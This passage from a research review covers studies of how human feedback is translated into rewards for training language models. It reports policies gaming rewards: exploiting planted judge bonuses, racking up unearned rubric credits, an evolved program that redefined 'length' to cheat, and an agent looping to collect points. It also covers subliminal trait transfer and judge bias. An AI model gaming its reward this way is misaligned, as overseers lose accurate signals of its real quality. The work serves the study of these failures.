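| Judge only labeled which answers were better | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to a translator that labels feedback, and its score is fairly low. The risk is greater when a model writes improved answers for training and a related model then checks the results. The judges mostly couldn't recognize their own students' answers, so the bias didn't depend on recognition. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features such as tone and sentence rhythm cut the score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%.

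Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones, which gives better evidence of actual error. GPT-4 wrongly favored answers from related models 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Warning it about the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may differ.

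This study's evidence that judges favor their own text is much weaker. GPT-4 Preview ranked just one place higher on a leaderboard it judged itself than on one based on human votes. Using a judge from an unrelated model family is still a simple precaution.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from data that seem meaningless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student became more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

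Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student generally had to share a base model, the network from which both were made, because two copies of a network respond to training in similar ways. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore also pushes the student's other behavior toward the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base isn't strictly necessary but helps greatly. When both models came from the same base, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

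The effect can also be fragile. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model answered "wolves" 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty prompt. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training, though in a very small model.

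A translator usually supplies labels or scores rather than text for the policy to imitate, but labels and scores can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write the number lists and a judge with a preference for a certain animal pick the better ones. Training on those choices increased the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices reduced it. The judge was a copy of the student's model, and the researchers calculated its choices from its internal probabilities. They found no clear effect when they tried a judge that wrote out its verdicts, as most judges used in practice do.

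*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's preference for certain animals passes to a student through the judge's scores in a standard reinforcement learning setup. It found a transfer in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text. The changes were small, typically shifting the relative odds of two animal names by about 7%, and they rarely affected which animal the student named. With judges built on a different model, the study detected no transfer. But when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of animals, some of these traits also appeared in the students' answers.

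A pipeline is therefore most exposed when its judge is a modified copy of the policy and supplies probabilities as rewards. Even then, it is unclear whether such a faint signal would matter next to the much stronger one from real complaints, because the experiments used small models and meaningless text. Human raters also pass on their tastes through labels, but they don't share a base model with the policy, so a rater's love of cats shouldn't show up in their labels on lists of random numbers.

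## Training runs: what happens when a policy optimizes the translated reward

A biased judge does limited harm when it scores a fixed set of answers, because it misjudges only some of them. But in training, the policy keeps generating new answers and repeats whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because of the judge's bias.

### The best of 100 answers

Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality plus an error from the translation, and the two are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given two random answers, the better one gets the higher reward 75% of the time.

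If we generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest reward, its reward is about 3.5 on average. Quality and error vary equally, so each makes up half of that on average, and the answer's true quality is about 1.8. Choosing by quality itself would have given 2.5. The search still helps, since a random answer has an average quality of 0. Searching 10,000 answers helps more, raising the average reward of the chosen answer to 5.4 and its quality to 2.7.

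The outcome is much worse if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x of at least 1. Three quarters of the errors then lie between 1 and 2, and the better of two random answers gets the higher reward about 80% of the time, more often than with normal errors. But the largest of 100 errors is typically around 12, far more than any difference in quality, so the answer with the highest reward is usually the one with the largest error. The chosen answer's average quality is about 0.3 when picking from 100 answers and about 0.03 when picking from 10,000, so the extra search makes the result worse.

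An engineer who compared these two rewards on ordinary pairs of answers would choose the one with the heavy-tailed errors. Agreement with people on such pairs is a poor measure of rare, very large errors, and a policy that searches for high scores will find those errors.

Reinforcement learning spreads this search over many rounds. In GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the runs below, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

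### Planted flaws

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known flaws to test whether a policy would find them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's rubric scores, plus a 0.5 bonus from a second judge whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a rigid format or self-praise. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

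The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and data set. In those runs the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus leveled off or fell. On instruction-following tasks, the exploitation began around step 116 for the favored words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The delay was longest for self-praise, which good answers seldom contained early in training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy missed the bonus in the other two combinations because it hardly ever produced the feature by chance. They suspect it might have found the bonus in a longer run, so a short run without hacking is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

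A bonus for self-praise could make the policy much worse. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Ordinary rubric rewards have flaws too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on automatically generated rubrics for medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, each graded the policy on held-out test questions.

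Both judges' scores rose at first. For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness would not explain this, because the two curves would still move together. The table gives the stronger judge's peak scores and their averages over the last 200 of 600 steps.

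| Model size (parameters) | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Two faults can produce such a decline. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the criteria may leave out something important even if the judge applies them correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

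With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, and another was accepting one that merely addressed the right topic.

The better judge did not solve the problem of criteria missing from the rubric. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they rated the answers of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B higher than those of the untrained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they rated the untrained policy's answers higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

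A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train on rubrics with a different balance. But the rubric item from the slime example has the same weakness, because a policy can satisfy it by adding a stock sentence about safety to every recipe.

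The result doesn't hold for every kind of task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics wrote four times as much as before, and two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The same judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and disagreed with each other in science.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The obvious response to a policy that writes too much is to penalize length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) tried this with Llama-3.2-3B and an ordinary reward model, which gives a single score without stating any criteria. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens (words or word fragments) and trained four policies at each level. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

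| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But at the highest penalty, the model was wrong more often and more confident, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Policies trained without a penalty didn't have these problems, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from a reward redirects the policy toward another feature that the reward also favors.

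Their explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. *HARVE* (2026) offers some support from other reward models. It paired good answers with versions altered to exploit a reward model, and eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. When the alteration removed hedges, one of the eight models preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs.

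The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 41% accuracy has a wide uncertainty interval of 29% to 52%. Still, an engineer who turned the parent's "too long" into a penalty like this would see shorter answers and could easily conclude that the translation had worked.

### Why a test on fixed answers can miss this

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, an answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, and the reward is the sum of the three. Removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages as follows:

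change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the covariances describe the answers that the starting policy writes. If its shorter answers tend to be more confident, Cov(length, confidence) is negative, so removing the reward for length raises confidence. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing that reward lowers quality. A test set written by other models or people does not contain these covariances, so the tester has to examine answers from the policies before and after the correction, and measure properties besides length, such as confidence and quality.

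They also show the problem in a published correction, which estimates how a reward model's scores rise with answer length and subtracts the trend. The correction worked by one measure. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

But when a reward model picks the best of 64 answers, it compares only answers to the same prompt. After the correction, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter answers within a prompt, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. Answers selected with the corrected reward won less often than those selected with the uncorrected reward for two of the five reward models, and slightly more often for two others. A different method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity,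 improved the selected answers for four of the five.

Of 30 published works on correcting such biases that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, none reported enough to rule out a substitution.

### Attacking a rubric before the policy does

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for finding flaws in rubrics before any training. A language model first writes a rubric for a request. An attacker, also a language model, then writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

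In one example, the request is about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics that a model wrote directly picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 72.8% when the system wrote and learned from ordinary answers instead of attacks, so the deliberate search for exploits accounts for much of the gain. In training, RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and test.

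But it can repair only defects that its own models detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model that misses an error when revising an answer also tends to miss it when judging one. A policy could exploit these missed errors.

Rubric dropout, the remedy named in the title of Yang, Guo and colleagues' paper, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step without changing the criteria themselves, so no single shortcut earns a reward every time. For the largest model on science questions, this raised the score late in the run from 50.4% to about 57%. The stronger judge's score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak by the end of the run, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

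### Who grades the result

A model also graded nearly all of these policies, so the evidence for hacking depends on another imperfect judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a training run that shows how much the choice of grader can matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 instruction-following prompts, with around seven criteria each, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Experts wrote the criteria, so the run tests the judge and the training but gives little evidence of how well a model translates what people want.

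The average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Reward hacking would have raised this score, so it doesn't explain the decline. On 81 prompts held out from training, the best of ten saved versions scored 0.795, up from 0.756. But that version was chosen by its score on those same prompts, which makes the gain look larger than it is, because picking the highest score favors versions that did well partly by chance.

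When Rao and Callison-Burch had both models answer again and GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the original gain may have been specific to Gemini, but the comparison can't show whether it was, because the answers changed along with the judge. The answers also became a third shorter, so training on a rubric doesn't always make a policy wordy.

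In simulated worlds, the true score doesn't depend on a second judge. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted classic grid worlds into text. In one, a boat is supposed to sail around a circuit and earns points for crossing arrow tiles. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells to collect the same points repeatedly, much like the agent that walked in circles under reward flooding.

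Çağatan and Zhao then trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden true score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already capable enough to find a rewarding routine at once, and they settled into it before trying anything safer. This is firmer evidence that hacking is real and not an artifact of the graders. However, the designers deliberately made the visible reward differ from the true one, and no language model translated human signals into a reward.

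None of the policies trained in these studies had more than 32 billion parameters. A much stronger policy might infer people's intent more accurately, or it might find flaws in the reward sooner.

### Compression as an explanation

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general account called the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want depends on many features z of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a score, e = C(z), so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can get the same score. Training then pushes the policy toward the high-scoring answers that are easiest to produce. Policies and evaluators may also adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots.

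The medical runs with the accurate judge fit this well. Their rubrics gave little weight to errors, and the policy's factual correctness declined. But mutual adaptation can't be necessary for exploitation, because the policies in these runs exploited training judges that did not change.

Rubric dropout is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Ignoring up to half of the criteria compresses each reward further, yet scores late in training mostly improved. Every criterion arguably still counts over many steps, but in that case the benefit comes from making the target less predictable, which compression alone doesn't explain.

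Wang and colleagues also expect hacking to get worse as models become more capable. The declines in the earlier table show no such trend between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On science questions, the declines were 15.9, 21.6 and 17.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also reports nearly the same growth in wrongly credited criteria for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These ranges are narrow, so the prediction could still hold for much larger models.

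The hypothesis also doesn't predict which shortcut a policy will take. Lamparth and colleagues found that the length penalty led to overconfidence, but they found no significant change in how often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer.

### Are readable rewards harder to hack?

If compression is the problem, a long list of separately scored criteria should be harder to exploit than one opaque number. None of these studies tests this by training the same policy on both kinds of reward and comparing how much it hacks each. Policies exploited both the readable rubrics and the opaque reward model with a length penalty, but the set-ups differ too much to tell which was exploited more.

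The closest comparison concerns bias in the training labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviors, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, and they estimated the initial weights from a model's rankings of answers.

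Given preference labels with a gender bias, opaque reward models largely reproduced the bias, while models trained with the readable reward showed much less of it. An opaque reward model can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, but fitting the readable one only changes the weights of the behaviors on its list.

Readable weights also made a fault easier to fix. Gaebler and colleagues noticed that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy. After they penalized it, the trained models' answers depended much less on the user's stated opinion, even on topics that were not in the training data. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The length penalty had also disturbed another behavior, but changing the models' political lean had little effect on harmfulness.

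The optimization was much weaker than in the other runs, however. For each prompt, Gaebler and colleagues trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set instead of using reinforcement learning, so the policy could not search for new answers that exploit the 89 scores.

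## Studies of people who inspect and correct the translation

Gaebler and colleagues could fix the sycophancy in their reward because they could read its weights. Much of the appeal of rubrics, reward code and preference summaries comes from the hope that other people can do the same. A parent who saw "likes short answers" in a summary could delete it before it affected the answer about the mortgage. This argument for readable translations has four premises:

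1. People can read the translation.
2. They notice when it is wrong.
3. Their correction changes the reward.
4. The reward follows the text.

Oversight needs all four. For instance, if the reward model's output doesn't depend on the summary's wording, the parent's correction has no effect. Gaebler and colleagues had also designed the reward they were reading, so their success is weak evidence of how well a parent would do.

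### Editing what a model infers from a choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the fullest test so far, in which people made choices and corrected a model's interpretation of each one right afterward. A choice alone doesn't show, for example, whether someone who picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* wants emotional depth or just isn't in the mood for a comedy.

To build a vocabulary for such reasons, a language model first reads 100 pairs of options and writes five reasons for choosing each option. It condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as humor intensity and emotional depth for movies, or privacy and moral integrity for moral dilemmas. The model then compares options on each dimension to give every option a score. A second model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers, and for each dimension, a regression finds the combination of these numbers that best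 predicts the scores.

After each choice, the participant sees statements about the three dimensions that stand out most, such as "You love action intensity". In one version of the task, they keep or remove each statement. In the other, they can change it to any of five levels, which run from "prefer to skip" to "love" for movies.

The estimator combines the choices with these edits. Let uₜ be the difference between the two options in choice t, measured on the ten dimensions, and let yₜ be 1 if the participant picked the first option and 0 otherwise. The estimated weights are

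θ̂ = argmin over θ of −Σₜ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here θ is a list of ten weights, one for each dimension. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second discourages extreme weights. The third pulls the weights toward θ̄, a prior built from the participant's edits. The number μ sets the strength of this pull, so the edits have no effect when μ = 0.

For each dimension, θ̄ is the average of the values the participant left in place, counting a removed statement as 0. If the model proposes a value of 2 for action intensity after each of four choices, and the participant removes the statement three times, the average falls from 2 to 0.5. The system then rescales all ten averages so that the prior is as large overall as an estimate from the choices alone.

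The third premise holds by construction here if μ is above 0, because the edits enter the formula directly, but it is not guaranteed to hold when someone edits a PLUS summary.

### What the names and the edits each added

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered two online experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on movies with 449. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 150, and every participant made 20 choices. The first group only made choices, and the researchers compared predictions based on the ten named dimensions with predictions based on ten random directions. The other two groups also edited the model's statements, and the researchers compared predictions based on the named dimensions with and without the edits.

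The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how accurately the estimate predicts choices left out of it. The live settings for λ and μ are those the interface used during the experiment. The researchers chose the tuned settings afterwards and tested them only on participants whose data they had not used to choose them.

| What the researchers added | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Movies, tuned | Movies, live |
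|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, replacing random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Edits that keep or remove a statement | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Edits that choose one of five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The named dimensions produced the larger gains, and these didn't require any corrections. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also predicted at least as well as ten directions chosen to capture the most variation between options. Making the model readable therefore didn't reduce its accuracy.

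The evidence for the edits is more mixed. With tuned settings, three of the four gains were statistically significant, but with live settings, only the 1.8-point gain for dilemmas was. A new use of the method would need a pilot study to find good settings. Edits helped most after the first few choices and less as more choices accumulated.

Some of the gain from edits may have come from using a prior at all rather than from people's corrections. If a participant keeps every statement, the prior depends only on their choices, so by the data-processing inequality it adds no information about the participant beyond those choices, though it could still improve predictions by making the estimate more stable. Comparing the edited prior with one built from the model's unedited statements would show how much the corrections contributed.

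Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one that didn't. They preferred the edited version in both experiments, most clearly for movies. Even the group whose edits had not improved predictions of their movie choices preferred it. Perhaps the edits captured tastes that 20 quick choices didn't show, just as the smart pantry owner's eating doesn't show that they want to eat fewer Doritos. Or perhaps people just like a description that repeats what they said. Either way, a user's approval of a summary isn't evidence that it predicts better.

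The method is also least proven on chatbot answers, where language model training would need it. Ten dimensions captured about 15% of the variation between movies or between dilemmas, but fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers. No participants edited statements about chatbot answers, and the researchers didn't train a policy on any of the estimated preferences.

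### Loopholes that appear after the search begins

People who use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, see what happens when a system optimizes a translation of their goal. The user describes a problem, an assistant drafts an evaluation function that scores candidate programs, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites programs to raise the score. AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, but the evaluation function plays the role of the reward. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed and interviewed 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months.

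Some of the mathematicians rarely wrote code, and one said they would never have gotten anywhere without the assistant. They generally didn't expect its first draft to be right. One kept the description brief because it seemed easier to see what the assistant guessed and then correct it.

Correcting the draft could also mean working out the goal in more detail. One participant wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible, but the score did not show whether the search was getting closer to a better solution. The participant considered partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that solving 99% of this problem is very different from solving all of it. A member of the development team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could explore while still favoring complete solutions.

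Before a long run, users could test the evaluation function on a small scale and look at pictures of the results. A critique agent, a language model with a list of known loopholes, also checked the setup. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent effectively caught common problems, but new problems still often appeared during the search. A participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." One program defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

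The mathematicians mostly found such problems by looking at scores, pictures and the mathematical objects the programs produced, since the programs could be more than a thousand lines long. The students who judged Eureka's humanoid also watched videos. People may therefore notice a bad reward more easily from its results than from its text, in which case someone has to run the search first. Many participants ran short experiments and fixed the evaluation function before starting a long run.

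The participants were experts who could often check an answer to the problems they worked on, and the system's developers were available in a shared chat. A parent, by contrast, couldn't check whether a slime recipe is safe by looking at a picture of it. The study also had no comparison group, and Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that the individual tools are effective.

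### Checking claims about oneself

People do have an advantage over any outside judge when the translation describes them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Their tool extracted facts from a user's messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond them. Each participant rated about twelve conclusions. The participant had picked half of them, and the tool had picked the other half as especially sensitive.

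Participants rated 77.2% of the 215 conclusions as accurate and were neutral about another 7.0%. The conclusions weren't chosen at random, so these figures don't estimate the tool's overall accuracy. Vague statements are also easy to agree with, so it would help to know how often participants accepted conclusions drawn from someone else's history.

The mistakes participants found resemble the over-inference in the slime example. One participant had pasted a job description, and the tool treated its details as facts about the participant. It treated another participant's single request as a habit. A third had brainstormed about acting for a business course, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Someone reading only the summary would have struggled to spot these errors, but the participants knew why they had written the original messages. The tool also linked each conclusion to those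 messages, and participants used the links to decide what to correct.

Participants were also uncomfortable with 15 of the accurate conclusions, some of which concerned gender identity or unpublished research. They sometimes wanted to limit how a true statement was used, or have it expire, rather than correct it. On a five-point scale, their comfort averaged 3.75 with the chatbot's provider using a conclusion to improve conversations and 2.58 with advertisers using it. A summary that users carry from one service to another would therefore need to let them control who can read it, as well as edit it.

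The study is good evidence that people can read such statements and notice some errors in them. It doesn't test the last two premises, because the conclusions came from a research tool instead of ChatGPT's own records, and no reward depended on them.

### Too much to read, and too easy to accept

A person can review twelve statements, but training can involve far more text. The model-written rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues contain roughly 300,000 criteria. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 800 hours. Reviewers can read a sample, which will probably reveal common faults but not rare ones.

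Someone who reads every criterion in a rubric and finds each one reasonable can still miss their combined effect. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric with ten checks, all of which an answer must pass. If each check wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and these errors are independent, the rubric passes only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers.

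Reviewers may also approve text because it sounds plausible. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. After a swap between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant praised the answer they had rejected as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

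Reviewing a rubric differs from the task in Wu's study because a reviewer knows the text may be wrong, whereas Wu's participants had no reason to suspect a swap and could no longer see both answers. People may also care more about their own complaint than about an answer to a stranger's question. But if a parent were shown only the line "likes short answers" and asked whether it is correct, the setup would be uncomfortably close to Wu's. Showing the original complaint next to the summary would at least let the parent compare the two.

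Model reviewers have a different weakness. When Wu openly pressed language model judges to abandon their choices, the median judge did so 91.4% of the time.

### Scores that depart from the text

The fourth premise can fail even if someone has read and approved every criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of medical criteria while keeping the conversation and answer fixed. A judge that followed the text should have reversed its verdict each time. Theirs did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but some may still not have been true opposites.

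A more careful test with newer judges found smaller problems. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept every description in a rubric and reversed only the numbers, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent. They converted the scores back to the original scale and counted how often the two versions agreed. Because judges don't always repeat their scores, the researchers also ran the original rubric twice. When scoring summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time with the same rubric and 80.8% of the time with the reversed one, a drop of about 17 points. For GPT-5.4 the drop was about 4 points. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Someone who edited only the descriptions would therefore not fully control the scores.

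Implicit aggregation, which worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, makes the problem harder to see because it uses a single overall rating. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which a judge's scores on the separate criteria explained between 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 74% (GPT-4o-mini) of the variation in its overall verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, most of the variation came from something a reader of the criteria would not see.

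A judge can also follow a rubric too literally. Teachers who grade essays by language learners may compare them with other learners' essays without writing this into the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that unwritten conventions like this are one possible reason why judges disagree with human raters in similar ways.

Asgari and colleagues, however, found strong evidence on the other side. They tested Claude models as judges of reports about security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, where they knew which reports were correct. The three judges passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports under six yes-or-no checks written by a person, but at most 4% under twelve checks written by a model, largely because the model's checks required content that nobody had asked for. The text of the rubric mattered far more than the choice of judge. With capable judges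 and simple yes-or-no checks, the fourth premise looks fairly safe, so errors in the text become more important.

### One model family in every role

In many pipelines, one company's models write the criteria, grade the answers and supply the policy being trained. Asgari and colleagues show how the criteria can change when a model also reviews them. They asked Claude models to look for ambiguities and gaps in the security rubrics, without giving them any human labels. The models started from checks written by a person and added requirements, such as advice on how to fix each weakness. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

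The models also removed useful checks. One rubric, which a model had revised using human labels, included a check for whether a report covered every other real weakness. The reviewing model deleted this check as vague, and the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. Across all revisions, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had contributed to failing a correct report.

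These failure rates depend on the rule that a report must pass every check. When the researchers let reports fail one check, the pass rate for correct reports under one model-written rubric rose from 6% to 69%. With a weighted sum, a report that missed an unnecessary requirement would lose only part of its reward. But a policy would still learn to include the advice every time, and a policy from the same model family as the reviewer might tend to include it anyway. The reward would then rise, and nothing in the records would show that a person had not asked for the advice.

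Agreement among models from the same family can make this look like reliability. Li and colleagues found that judges can favor answers from models trained on the judges' own output. If the rubric, the judge's assessment and the policy's answer all leave out the three-year-old in the slime example, a person who reads them will see no disagreement and may not think of the child either.

The evidence for this combined effect is still indirect, because Asgari and colleagues didn't train a policy. All their reviewers and judges were Claude models, so the study didn't test whether a reviewer from another family would have done better. Reading the training data isn't a complete safeguard either. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that model-written data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

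### Labels offer less to inspect

Defenders of readable translations can reply that a reward model trained directly on labels gives people even less to correct. Such a model consists of millions or billions of weights, with no sentences that people could read and object to.

Wu's other experiments support this reply. Wu trained reward models on human preference data after swapping some of the labels, so that they marked the rejected answer as better. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which an engineer could easily overlook. Swapping half of them left no information about which answer was better. The resulting reward model did no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 answers, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. If half the criteria in a rubric rewarded the wrong behavior, almost anyone who read a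 few of them would be alarmed.

Labels can also be inspected. Movva and colleagues found and corrected votes against refusals in theirs, but they needed a trained network and a statistical analysis to find them, whereas a parent can object to "likes short answers" on sight. A person chose each label directly, so a pipeline that replaces labels with text nobody reads loses that direct link to people's choices without adding any oversight.

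## How to audit a translation

A company that translates a million complaints can't show every translation to the person who complained, so it has to rely on samples and tests. These are most useful when they examine one link at a time, because a bad policy alone doesn't reveal which link failed. The links run from the human signal to the text, from the text to the score, and from the score to the trained policy. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly evaluate the fidelity of the feedback apart from the ability of the policy.

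### From signal to text

The most direct check is to draw translations at random and have people compare each one with the original signal. Reviewers notice an invented point more easily than a missing one, so it helps if they list the points in the original signal before they see the translation.

If reviewers agree with 86% of 400 translations, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 400) = 0.017, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.4 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 83% or 89%. With 100 translations, the margin would be 6.8 points. Small groups need their own samples because a general sample includes too few of their translations. If 5% of users are parents of small children, the 400 translations include about 20 of theirs, and the margin for that group is 15 points.

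If a rare fault occurs in a share f of translations, the chance of drawing at least one example in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of translations with the fault | 100 checks | 400 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 98% |
| 1%, but reviewers notice only half the cases | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 33% |

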